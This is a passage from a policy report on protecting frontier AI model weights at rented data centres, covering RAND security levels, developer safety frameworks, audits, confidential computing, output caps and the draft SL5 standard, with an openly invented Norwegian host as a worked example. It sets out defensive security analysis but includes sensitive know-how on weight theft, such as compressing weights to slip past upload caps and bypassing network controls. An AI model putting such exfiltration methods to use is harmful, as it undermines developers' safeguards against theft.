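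RAND considered only theft, so its security levels show little about whether a host could sabotage a model or lose power during a training run. It also mostly assumed that any state attacker was foreign. It warns that weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services act against companies on their own soil, because the state can use police and legal powers there as well as hackers.

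A training host needs a further assessment because it may see the developer's methods as well as the model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's approach to these methods and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Someone can learn a valuable technique from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so limits on outgoing data do little to protect it. The paper's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. For a host, that would mean keeping its engineers away from the developer's code unless a repair requires access.

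Developers do not publish their security levels. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

### What developers promise for their strongest models

RAND does not say which security level each model needs. Developers decide this in their safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for a model that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. For a model that could replace the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or could automate AI research, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

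These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if others do not. For models that could help with weapons, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which it calls ASL-3. For models that could automate research, it plans ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. Its firmer promises depend on what its competitors do. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It has also made commitments meant to keep it in line with the recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them.

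Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate security. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not put the necessary measures in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises less, arguing that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

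That may be a reason to keep training, but it is a poor reason to accept a weakly protected host, because a developer can move its newest model to a better-protected one and keep competing if that host has spare chips. If it has none, the developer faces much the same choice between security and speed.

Other developers have also linked security to capability. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 recommended roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help with weapons or cyber attacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 required stronger security for models it graded High or Critical, but did not use RAND's levels.

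Many of these commitments are too vague for an outsider to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven developers scored zero for internal audit. The scores were based on what developers had written, so a company with good security but a thin document would still have scored badly. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), but that is small compared with hosting contracts worth billions.

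### Whether the promises cover hosts

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post about Anthropic's earlier policy, points out that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its hosts. If four hosts reach SL4 and a fifth reaches only SL2, a rational attacker will target the fifth.

The post argues that Anthropic had committed to resisting corporate espionage teams, including any at the companies that hosted its weights, and probably could not. But Anthropic (2026) records that in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from its ASL-3 security standard. The post suggests, as a best guess, that Anthropic counted a host's employees as insiders and its executives as sophisticated insiders, which would put the executives outside the commitment. The critic called this an extreme stretch of the word "insider".

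The dispute matters because a developer's usual safeguards may not apply to a host's staff. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 included requiring several people's approval before anyone received temporary access to the weights, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. An administrator at the host might reach the machine holding the weights without using Anthropic's approval system.

The main provisions of the 2026 policy set no separate security level for hosts. The closest provision requires the officer responsible for the policy to review major contracts for consistency with it. Anthropic also suggests that companies bound by a credible common safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Until such a regime exists, a developer that rents from a rival should include that rival among the parties that might steal its weights.

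### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about where weights are stored. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

Signatories of the code must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. This is close to SL3, which an earlier draft named. To meet the goal, they must keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and detect attempts to copy them to unmanaged devices. They must also restrict entry to data centres, inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices, and check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could reach the weights. The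 code recommends confidential computing where appropriate. Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

These duties fall on the developer, but they cover the model's physical infrastructure and apply wherever the weights are. A developer that rents from Halden Compute, the invented Norwegian host, would have to write the inspections and background checks into its contract with Halden, because securing only its own offices would not satisfy the code.

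The code does not require every signatory to resist a determined state, but a developer must consider other attackers it expects. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download, much as under the American rule of 2025. The exemption makes sense when the risk is theft, but a host could still tamper with an exempt model that a hospital relies on.

### What the common audits examine

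When asked about security, hosts usually provide audit reports and certificates, most of which follow one of four schemes. Two of the schemes draw on NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Scheme | What the assessors examine | Who certifies, and how often | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
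| SOC 2 | The host's own controls, against general criteria for security and optional ones such as availability and confidentiality | An independent accounting firm reports, usually every year | None |
| ISO 27001 | The host's system for finding and managing security risks | An accredited body; the certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks | None fixed; the host assesses its own threats |
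| FedRAMP High | About 400 controls from NIST 800-53 | An accredited assessor tests yearly; the government authorises the service | None fixed; the grade depends on the harm a breach could do |
| US defence impact levels | FedRAMP controls, plus rules on staff, location and separation from other customers | The Defense Information Systems Agency authorises; assessors return yearly | None fixed; the grade depends on how sensitive the data are |

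In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, accountants judge whether a host's controls are well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A developer should ask for a Type 2 report and read the exceptions, which list the tests that failed.

An ISO 27001 certificate covers only the sites and activities the host chose to include. Halden might have a valid certificate for its head office in Oslo but not for the data centre in Narvik where it wants to put the model. The host also decides which controls its risks call for, so two certified hosts may protect their server rooms quite differently.

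Of the four defence levels, level 2 covers information that is public or not very sensitive, levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. At level 5 the host must keep the data in places under American jurisdiction and separate from ordinary commercial customers' data. Level 5 is therefore a better guide for model weights than SOC 2, but the agency authorises hosts for defence work, so most neoclouds will never apply.

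Assessors can complete any of these audits without judging whether the host could stop a particular attacker. RAND lists compliance with FedRAMP High as one of dozens of measures at SL4. It lists compliance with NIST 800-171, a shorter set of rules for contractors with sensitive government information, as one of the measures at SL3. So a host that complies with FedRAMP High meets one requirement of SL4 and may fail many of the others.

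### What the standards leave out

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines how well widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and NIST 800-53, suit AI training. It considers a simple case, a data centre with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models, and assumes no particular make of chip. It looks for places where the standards' assumptions about the site's design, and about what its defenders can see and block, no longer hold.

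One such assumption concerns the network, where ordinary defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving the data centre. In a training cluster, enormous amounts of data pass between the chips over links that have no points where security equipment could inspect it. An intruder who is already inside may therefore be hard to notice. The management controllers make this worse, because someone who takes over the system that runs them can spread across the whole cluster.

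The Foundation for American Innovation found that the standards also do not protect checkpoints well enough. An auditor may treat checkpoints as ordinary backups, but each one is a portable copy of the model. Hosts may also hesitate to respond to a suspected intruder during a training run, because stopping to investigate wastes a great deal of computing time and the suspicion may be wrong. Outside classified sites, the standards rarely require adequate protection against leaking signals. Buyers also have little power over the few companies that make AI hardware.

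The Foundation for American Innovation suggests starting from an existing standard, NIST 800-53's controls for high-impact systems, and writing a supplement for AI training. Hosts would give checkpoint storage and the management network their strictest protection, vet firmware suppliers, and prepare responses to incidents such as stolen weights or a poisoned checkpoint. The industry would also agree on names for these incidents so that hosts could report them consistently.

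These are sensible proposals, and a developer could put most of them in a contract now. But the analysis compares standards with a typical design, so it can't show how many real data centres have these weaknesses. Its single-owner case also leaves out the rented sites that most developers depend on. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, that if a host does not properly clear a chip's memory between customers, the next customer may be able to read data the previous one left there.

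### Microsoft's supervised engineers

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The systems were at impact levels 4 and 5, where defence rules restrict access to American citizens and permanent residents. Microsoft dealt with this restriction by using "digital escorts", who were Americans with security clearances. An engineer in China would describe what needed doing, and the escort would enter the commands.

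The escorts were supposed to prevent anything harmful, but many did not know enough to recognise it. ProPublica reported that some were former soldiers with little programming experience, earning barely more than the minimum wage. An engineer could have hidden a malicious instruction in a routine-looking script, though ProPublica did not find that anyone had.

Microsoft said that its staff and contractors followed government requirements, that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it had told the government about the escorts during the authorisation process. It also cited other safeguards, including an internal review of support requests. Within days of the report, it announced that teams in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud. The department sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and called for an outside audit. ProPublica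 later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the department. The plan described escorted access by unscreened staff but did not mention that some of these staff were in China.

The arrangement had lasted for about a decade at a host with some of the most demanding authorisations for unclassified data. An assessor could have confirmed that an escort accompanied every session without learning whether the escort understood what was being done. An auditor of a model's host should therefore watch some real repairs, including remote ones, find out which country each engineer works from, and ask the supervisor to explain the last few commands.

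### Matching evidence to questions

An audit works better if the developer first writes down what it needs to know, since each kind of evidence misses some things. A penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, can show that a host's defenses are weak but not who already has access.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate or audit report | Has an outsider checked the listed controls at this site? | Anything outside its scope or dates |
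| Site visit | Do the doors, guards and cabling match the plans? | Night shifts, remote staff and problems the host hid before the visit |
| Penetration test | Can skilled attackers get in within a set time and under agreed rules? | Methods the rules forbade, and attackers with more time |
| Staff records | Who can enter or log in, from where, and did the host vet them? | Someone a foreign service recruited after the check |
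| Incident history | What has gone wrong, and how quickly did the host notice and tell customers? | Intrusions nobody discovered; a new host may have no history |

Suppose a developer wants Halden's Narvik site to meet SL3. The developer lists every machine there that will store weights, checkpoints or encryption keys, and finds that Halden's ISO certificate does not cover them. Halden's SOC 2 Type 2 report does cover the site, but in it the accountants noted that Halden had taken three weeks to cancel some former contractors' passes. The developer can check whether this still happens by comparing the door log with the list of current, vetted staff.

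The developer then hires two teams of testers. One tries to enter the server hall with a forged work order, and the other starts with an ordinary engineer's password and tries to copy out a dummy file as large as the model. At SL3, RAND expects these tests to involve an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the host's designs and code. If the testers get the file out, Halden has not reached SL3, even if it holds security certificates. If they fail, the developer learns less, because the testers may have had only three weeks, while a criminal syndicate could spend months.

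Audit results also go out of date. Guo and Tomlinson observe that conventional audits give a snapshot, but large AI data centres change constantly, and some of their hardware fails every day or even every hour. They recommend automated, real-time logs and designing data centres from the start to produce continuous evidence.

### Who should audit, and what they may see

A host usually chooses and pays the firm that certifies it, which gives the firm a reason to be lenient. The developer can send its own inspectors, but if only one host has enough chips, the developer may be reluctant to find a fault that rules that host out. Government inspectors depend less on the deal and may know more about how foreign intelligence services work. However, a host abroad may not want another state's officials in its server room, and its own government may forbid their visit.

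The choice of auditor should depend on the security level. For SL2, a certification firm and some checks by the developer are probably enough. SL3 needs the kind of specialist testing described for Halden. At SL4, RAND wants testers with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, and it expects SL5 to require help from the national security community. Government clearances could be one way to vet auditors, but Thiergart considers the American clearance process too slow for the AI industry, which also relies heavily on foreign staff.

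Making such audits compulsory would have drawbacks. In a separate study of American security regimes, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation and create barriers for small companies. It also questions whether self-regulation is adequate, because developers compete and their voluntary commitments are inconsistent. A reasonable compromise would be to require the expensive tests only of hosts that want to host the most capable unpublished models, and to accept ordinary certification from the others.

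Voluntary outside review is still limited. Anthropic plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but the reviewer will not judge whether the results were good. The reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had reviewed a hosting contract on time without assessing the host.

Some secrecy is unavoidable. Publishing guards' schedules or a full network diagram would help intruders, so hosts normally share SOC 2 reports only under confidentiality agreements. A cloud company may also refuse tests that could affect other customers or reveal their data. Governments withhold what they know about attackers. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most auditors therefore cannot test a host against everything states have done, and a host with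 no recorded incidents may have had an intrusion that nobody noticed.

A host could let an auditor see everything but publish only the audit's scope and date, the level tested, and whether any serious faults remain. This would give developers enough to compare sites without showing anyone how to break in. Anthropic proposes something similar for its risk reports, where external reviewers would see almost the whole text and comment publicly on whether Anthropic was right to withhold parts of it.

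### The search for an official standard

The United States has not yet finished an official security standard for AI data centres. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security sites, and NIST says it is developing them. In July 2026 NIST held a two-day workshop and published Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which acknowledges that AI data-centre security lacks established standards. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September, and NIST intends to use the analysis as groundwork for later guidelines.

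Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site and building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to related work. A host could therefore follow all their recommendations and still employ a technician it had never vetted. The workshop did cover physical security. According to the agenda (NIST, 2026), Luis Cosio of the SL5 group presented an adaptation of ICD 705 for frontier AI data centres. ICD 705 sets the American intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms.

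Another NIST draft, on managing AI-related cybersecurity risks, would be hard to audit against. It suggests priorities and further reading but gives no specific instructions for achieving the outcomes it recommends, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.

It is also unclear who would enforce a standard. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that the government has not designated data centres as a critical infrastructure sector, so no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to them or leading the response to an attack. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that NIST write a standard with the defence and homeland security departments. That would bring in people who know how states attack, though they might be reluctant to publish what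 they know.

Until a common standard appears, each developer has to write its own list of requirements. It can combine NIST 800-53's high-impact controls with the additions for AI training and the site and staff measures from the RAND level it has chosen. But a host with four such customers may face four different audits, with results that are hard to compare. A common standard would avoid that duplication, but its drafters might set it at a level most existing hosts could already meet, perhaps around SL2, which is too low for the newest models.

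## Limiting what an approved host can reach

Because an audit cannot show whom a host will hire next month, a developer should also set up the site so that the host's staff can keep the machines running but cannot read the model's weights. This takes several measures because the weights are exposed in different ways in storage, during loading, while the model runs, and when data leaves the building.

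### Keys that the developer keeps

The simplest measure is for the developer to encrypt the weights before sending them to the host, and to keep the key. Suppose an American developer wants to run a model at the Narvik site of Halden Compute, the invented Norwegian host. The developer encrypts the weights in its own building, sends them to Narvik, and stores the key in a hardware security module, a sealed device that uses keys without revealing them. Anyone at Halden who copies the weights from a drive gets only scrambled data.

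This works less well if the module belongs to the host. Large clouds offer "customer-managed" keys, but the key usually stays in the cloud company's equipment while the customer decides who may use it. That stops an employee from snooping, but the customer still relies on the cloud company to enforce the permissions. If the developer keeps the module in its own building, Halden has to ask the developer before a machine can load the model, and the developer can refuse.

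Each site should have a different key, so that a key leaked in Narvik does not expose a copy in Texas. During training, the software has to encrypt every checkpoint before writing it to Halden's drives. The developer needs a backup of its keys, since losing them would make the stored model unreadable to everyone.

Withholding a key stops a machine from loading the model again, but it doesn't erase weights that a running machine has already decrypted. The developer therefore has to be careful about which machines receive the key.

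### Attestation before the key is released

Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about what it is and what software it is running, lets the developer check a machine remotely. A chip with this feature carries a secret identity key from the factory. As the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of each piece of firmware and software. The developer's key server then sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs the hashes together with that number, which proves that the statement is not a recording of an old one.

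The server checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hashes with a list of versions the developer has approved. If both checks pass, it encrypts the model's key so that only the protected part of that machine can open it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* compares the protected part to a vault that must prove it is genuine and intact before it receives anything valuable. The software inside can also check the weights' hash as it loads them, so a copy altered on the drive will fail the check.

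Suppose a Halden engineer installs a version of the system software that can save a machine's memory for debugging. The hash changes, so the server withholds the key and the model does not load. The engineer may have meant no harm, but the developer learns about the change before it exposes any weights.

Irregular, a security company that published a white paper on the subject with Anthropic, says attestation lets the parties confirm that a program does not copy or leak confidential data. That is true only if someone has examined the approved program closely enough to know that it doesn't. Attestation also cannot show who has physical access to the machine.

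The key server also has to be available at all hours, because hardware in a large cluster fails constantly and machines need the server whenever they restart. If the server goes down, Halden's machines will keep working until their next restart and then sit idle. The developer can run spare servers elsewhere, but it has to guard each one as carefully as the keys.

### Confidential computing on current chips

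Once a machine has the key, confidential computing keeps its operator from reading the weights while the model runs. The main processor and the AI chip set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and prevent other software from reading its memory. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, even a malicious cloud company with full administrative control of the server cannot see the data inside. Anthropic's white paper describes using confidential computing to protect what users send and receive, as well as the model's weights and design.

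The quality of this protection depends on the chip. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks rely on a protected area in the server's main processor, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that wrote the standard, wants the AI chip to enforce both itself, so that someone who took over the main processor still couldn't read the weights. Nvidia's newer Rubin system extends encryption across a whole rack of chips, VentureBeat reports.

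When *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, compared Google's AI chips (TPUs) with Nvidia's, TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. This matters to Anthropic, which trains and runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. A developer could keep its newest model off chips that lack the feature, but that would be expensive while computing power is scarce.

Many hosts may also have little experience with confidential computing. VentureBeat reported on a survey which found that 18% of organisations used it in production and another 57% were running pilots. The survey was conducted by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology.

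### What the chip makers leave out

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* points out that the attacks chip makers say their products should resist generally do not include physical ones. This is a very large gap for a developer that rents from a host, because the host's technicians handle the machines every day. Academic researchers have defeated the protections of several kinds of such hardware, often with physical access. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, sees promise in the technology for restricting and monitoring AI, but thinks it unclear whether its security assumptions are acceptable.

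Chip makers generally do not promise that the machine will keep working, since whoever operates it can turn it off. The developer also has to trust the makers themselves, who use their keys to approve firmware and certify each chip's identity. A thief who stole those keys could make a compromised chip look genuine.

### Dedicated machines and the people near them

Dedicated machines remove one group of potential attackers, the host's other customers. The developer should reserve whole servers, along with their storage and network switches, because another customer on a shared switch might interfere with the developer's traffic. The developer also needs to know who can use the servers' management controllers. If Halden runs all its controllers from one system, a fault in that system could affect the developer's servers even if they are in a locked cage.

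The developer can require two people to approve dangerous actions, such as changing the list of approved software. A written rule is easy to ignore, so the draft SL5 standard calls for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. If a Halden engineer holds one part of the key and an employee of the developer holds the other, a corrupt manager at either company would need help from someone at the other company. But the second person has to understand the request, and many of Microsoft's digital escorts did not understand the requests they handled.

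The task force would sort staff into five tiers by what they can reach. Everyone would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two tiers, the employer would also interview applicants and their references. It would repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Only people in the highest tier could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them would always have to be present.

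Private companies can't see police and intelligence files as a government can, and the task force concedes that their vetting has inherent limits. It has not settled how to screen people who aren't American citizens or who work in offices abroad, or whether its monitoring is practical under the stricter privacy laws of California and Illinois. The developer would face both problems in Narvik, where Norwegian law would determine what Halden could ask its electricians.

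### The arithmetic of an output cap

If the site's physical security is good, a thief has to send the weights out over a network, and the developer can limit that network's speed. A connection of ten gigabits per second can carry one terabyte in about 13 minutes. To make the copying take six months, the period used to set the limit in the abandoned American test of 2025, the developer would have to cap the connection at roughly 0.5 megabits per second, about a twenty-thousandth of the original speed.

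A cap of 0.5 megabits per second still lets through enough text for nearly 400,000 average users. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) calculate that each token, which is a word or part of a word, takes at most about 16.6 bits to send. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 5,000 words. At four tokens for every three words, each user needs about 111,000 bits a day, and the cap lets through about 43 billion.

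Compression can raise that number. Rinberg and colleagues used a second language model to predict chatbot text and sent only the information needed to correct the predictions. This reduced the text to about a tenth of its size without losing any of it, so the same cap could serve about four million users. But the sender and receiver must calculate identical predictions, and tiny numerical differences between machines can make a message unreadable.

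The cap has to be tighter if the thief has less to send.

| Data a thief must send | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Cap that stretches it to six months | Users served, uncompressed text | Users served, text at a tenth of its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 1 megabit per second | 800,000 | 8 million |
| 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 0.5 megabits per second | 400,000 | 4 million |
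| 100 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 0.05 megabits per second | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 62.5 gigabytes (1 terabyte shrunk 16 times) | 50 seconds | 0.03 megabits per second | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 10 gigabytes (1 terabyte shrunk 100 times) | 8 seconds | 0.005 megabits per second | 4,000 | 40,000 |

The last two rows matter because thieves can compress the weights too. Brown and colleagues estimate that compression could shrink weights by 16 to 100 times, which would cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. Under a cap of 0.5 megabits per second, a thief could copy out one terabyte of weights, compressed 16 times, in about 11 days. A cautious developer would therefore base the cap on the compressed size. A smaller model also needs a tighter cap, though it is usually less worth stealing.

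A very popular service cannot use a cap this low. With 100 million users at ten pages a day, a developer would have to send about 128 megabits per second, enough to transfer a terabyte in about 17 hours. Compressing the answers to a tenth of their size would extend that to about a week. Pictures and speech use far more capacity than text, and about 16 simultaneous voice calls at 32 kilobits per second each would fill the whole 0.5 megabits per second. According to the discussion under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the method depends on ordinary traffic being similar in size to the weights, and the proposal's defenders there think this is reasonably likely for a developer's most capable model. Whether they are right depends heavily on how many people use that model and what they ask it to produce.

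These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection, but then users would stop receiving answers and someone would notice. A careful thief would have to hide the weights among real answers, which would take longer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message leave only if it matches an incoming request, and strictly checking the identity of people who send requests. It also reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

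An intruder who controls the servers could disable a cap on outbound data set in their software, so the draft standard calls for hardware that enforces it. At a rented site the host normally runs the network, and a technician could bypass the device with a cable. The developer should therefore own the device and keep it inside the developer's locked cage, with no other connection leading out. The developer also has to add up the caps across all its sites. If ten sites hold the same model and each has a cap of 0.5 megabits per second, a total of one terabyte could leave in 18 days.

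Rinberg and colleagues suggest stricter caps for stronger models. In their most extreme version, the strongest model gives only one-bit, yes-or-no answers to questions from a smaller model, which writes the full reply outside the protected area. They tested this with Anthropic's Claude models on problems that the small model had failed and the large one had solved. Ten such answers helped the small model solve 23% to 72% of these problems on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

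The large model was given the correct solutions when it answered, so it may do worse in real use. The small model also improved by questioning itself, correcting 19% of these problems on school-level mathematics, compared with 23% with the large model's help. The design might suit a few very dangerous models, but most customers paying for the strongest model would not accept so little of its ability.

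### The draft SL5 standard

The task force combined most of these measures in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026. The standard is meant to let developers reach SL5, RAND's highest grade, by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding that they need it. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. The task force had in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model would be more valuable for its own work than for sale. Such a developer could more easily do without an internet connection.

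The SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. It can link several sites and offices, but each link must pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. The machines that handle weights sit in weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated areas of the network that must each fit inside one building. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send requests to an enclave and receive answers, but they cannot reach the weights.

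Inside an enclave, only programs that the developer has tested, signed and put on an approved list may run. Programmers cannot type in commands and see what happens, as they normally would. They can try out new code in the rest of the network, where models may also write and run their own experiments in confined environments.

A hardware cap limits how much data can leave each enclave, although the task force has not yet proposed a figure. To save capacity, a developer could remove a model's working notes from its answers, or release only a research plan and have weaker models execute it. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted drives.

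The buildings would follow rules based on those for American intelligence agencies' secure rooms. They would need interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in and racks that block stray radio signals, and wireless devices would be banned. Halden's engineers in Oslo could not log in to repair a server in Narvik unless the Oslo office was built to the same rules.

Confining each enclave to one building would be hardest on developers that spread a training run over several sites. Each site trains on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their results by exchanging updates that can be as large as the model. In conventional training they do this after every step, often within seconds. Under a cap that makes a terabyte take six months to leave an enclave, the sites could not exchange these updates over the network.

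The task force mentions one speculative alternative, in which sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would exchange updates once a day on physical drives. It acknowledges that its rules may make training across sites infeasible. A developer whose next model needs more chips than one building can hold would then have to build a bigger site, invent a different way to train, or accept weaker protection. The task force is asking for evidence on whether even several encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance link from a capable state.

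It lists several other open questions:

- Can private companies vet staff well enough without a government's help?
- Can anyone reliably detect training data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model? The task force considers the best present methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers.
- Will chips with the required security features be available in time?
- Is it enough for the developer's own security chief to certify a site, as the draft allows?

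The last of these is a serious weakness if the developer wants to use the standard to reassure a government or the public. As with other audits, the person who certifies the site would have a reason to be lenient.

### RAND's design for running a finished model

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for a data center that only runs trained models. It also aims at SL5, but the site does not need to exchange training updates or run researchers' experiments, so its designers can leave out many features an attacker might use.

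An operator can divide the site into strictly separate parts and connect them with data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. An optical diode, for example, has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Questions can come in through one diode and answers can go out through another, so an intruder has no ordinary two-way connection to exploit. The outgoing diode could still carry weights, so the design also has to control what passes through it. For the most important parts, RAND relies on formal methods, mathematical proofs that a component will behave as specified. Such proofs are much easier for small, simple components than for a general-purpose server.

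RAND's summary describes the operating restrictions but doesn't estimate their cost in money. The site has limited connectivity, its software is fixed, and few people may enter. Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, which works out how to protect an AI data centre from a state. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young accepted delays and intermittent service, custom equipment, restricted deliveries and as few staff on site as possible.

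Users of such a site might have to wait for their answers. The operator could not quickly install a better model or fix software flaws, and broken chips might have to wait for a scheduled visit. Comer and Young also think that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefits. If they are right, a developer that wants this protection will have to commission a new building rather than rent and convert a hall in an existing one.

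RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and trial projects, but accepts that the design's restrictions make it unsuitable for general use. Emergency services should examine those restrictions closely before choosing it, because it is meant to ensure confidentiality and integrity but not constant availability.

RAND believes that such sites can be built today with proven technology, while the SL5 Task Force is unsure whether the chips it needs will be ready in time. These positions are compatible, because a sealed site with fixed software probably has less demanding chip requirements than a network where researchers train new models. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its confidence is based more on the track record of the individual technologies than on experience with a complete site.

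### Whether engineering can replace ownership checks

Supporters of confidential computing sometimes suggest that it will make trust in the host unnecessary. Irregular describes cloud services in which "no party needs to trust another" with confidential information. If this were true of model weights, a developer could rent from almost any neocloud without the considerable work of tracing its shareholders and lenders.

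The claim is fairly convincing for threats from a distance. Suppose Halden misses a payment and its bank in Shanghai seizes the chips. Once the machines lose power, the bank has encrypted drives and no key. The developer loses its service in Narvik, but the weights are probably safe. The same protections would stop a Halden administrator who tried to copy the model from an office in Oslo.

They are much less convincing if the bank first uses its veto to get a compliant chief executive appointed. That executive could give a hostile technician months alone with running machines, and chip makers exclude that kind of attack from their guarantees. The developer's cage, cameras and two-person rule would help, but Halden controls the building around them, and the owner can replace the guards an ordinary thief would have to get past.

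Engineering offers even less protection against interruption, which an owner can cause without reading the weights. Outsiders can also interrupt the work. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* points out that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. It cites Iranian state media's claim that Iran's Revolutionary Guard targeted a data centre in Bahrain for supporting American military and intelligence operations. Encryption cannot prevent a missile strike or stop an owner from locking the developer out, so a developer that cannot tolerate losing a site needs spare capacity under a different owner, preferably in another country.

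The developer also has to trust the chip maker. For an American company this may add little risk, because it depends on Nvidia's chips whichever host it uses. A European developer that chose a European host to avoid American influence would still rely on an American manufacturer's keys and updates.

Export law is another reason to keep checking owners, since encryption does not exempt a host from the licence rules for chips.

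Technical protection can still change which owners are acceptable. With the developer's own keys, attested machines and a tight cap, the Chinese state investor's 15% stake in Halden might be tolerable even for a fairly sensitive model, as long as the stake carried no board seat and no say over who enters the site. The bank would still have to give up its veto before Halden received the developer's newest model.

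## A worked case: hosting American AI in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building one of the largest sites for American AI outside the United States. The American government has approved the main host, G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that once worked with Huawei. A developer that rents space there still has to decide which models to send, because the published approval covers chips and does not describe how anyone will protect the model weights.

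### How G42 changed suppliers

G42 runs data centres and cloud services and also has businesses in spacecraft and genomics. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a member of the royal family, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. American officials feared that Chinese companies could obtain advanced technology through the Middle East. In October 2023, the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to parts of the region, which gave those officials strong bargaining power, as Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* explains.

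That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese equipment to keep its American partners. By February 2024, G42 said it had also given up its investments in China. Press reports suggested that another Abu Dhabi investment company overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon had taken over those investments, which would have kept him connected to them.

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to use American rather than Chinese technology. Microsoft said that a binding agreement, usually called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, was the first of its kind and gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security and responsible use. The companies published the agreement's aims but not its full text, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach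 or who checks for one.

### The agreement of May 2025 and the campus

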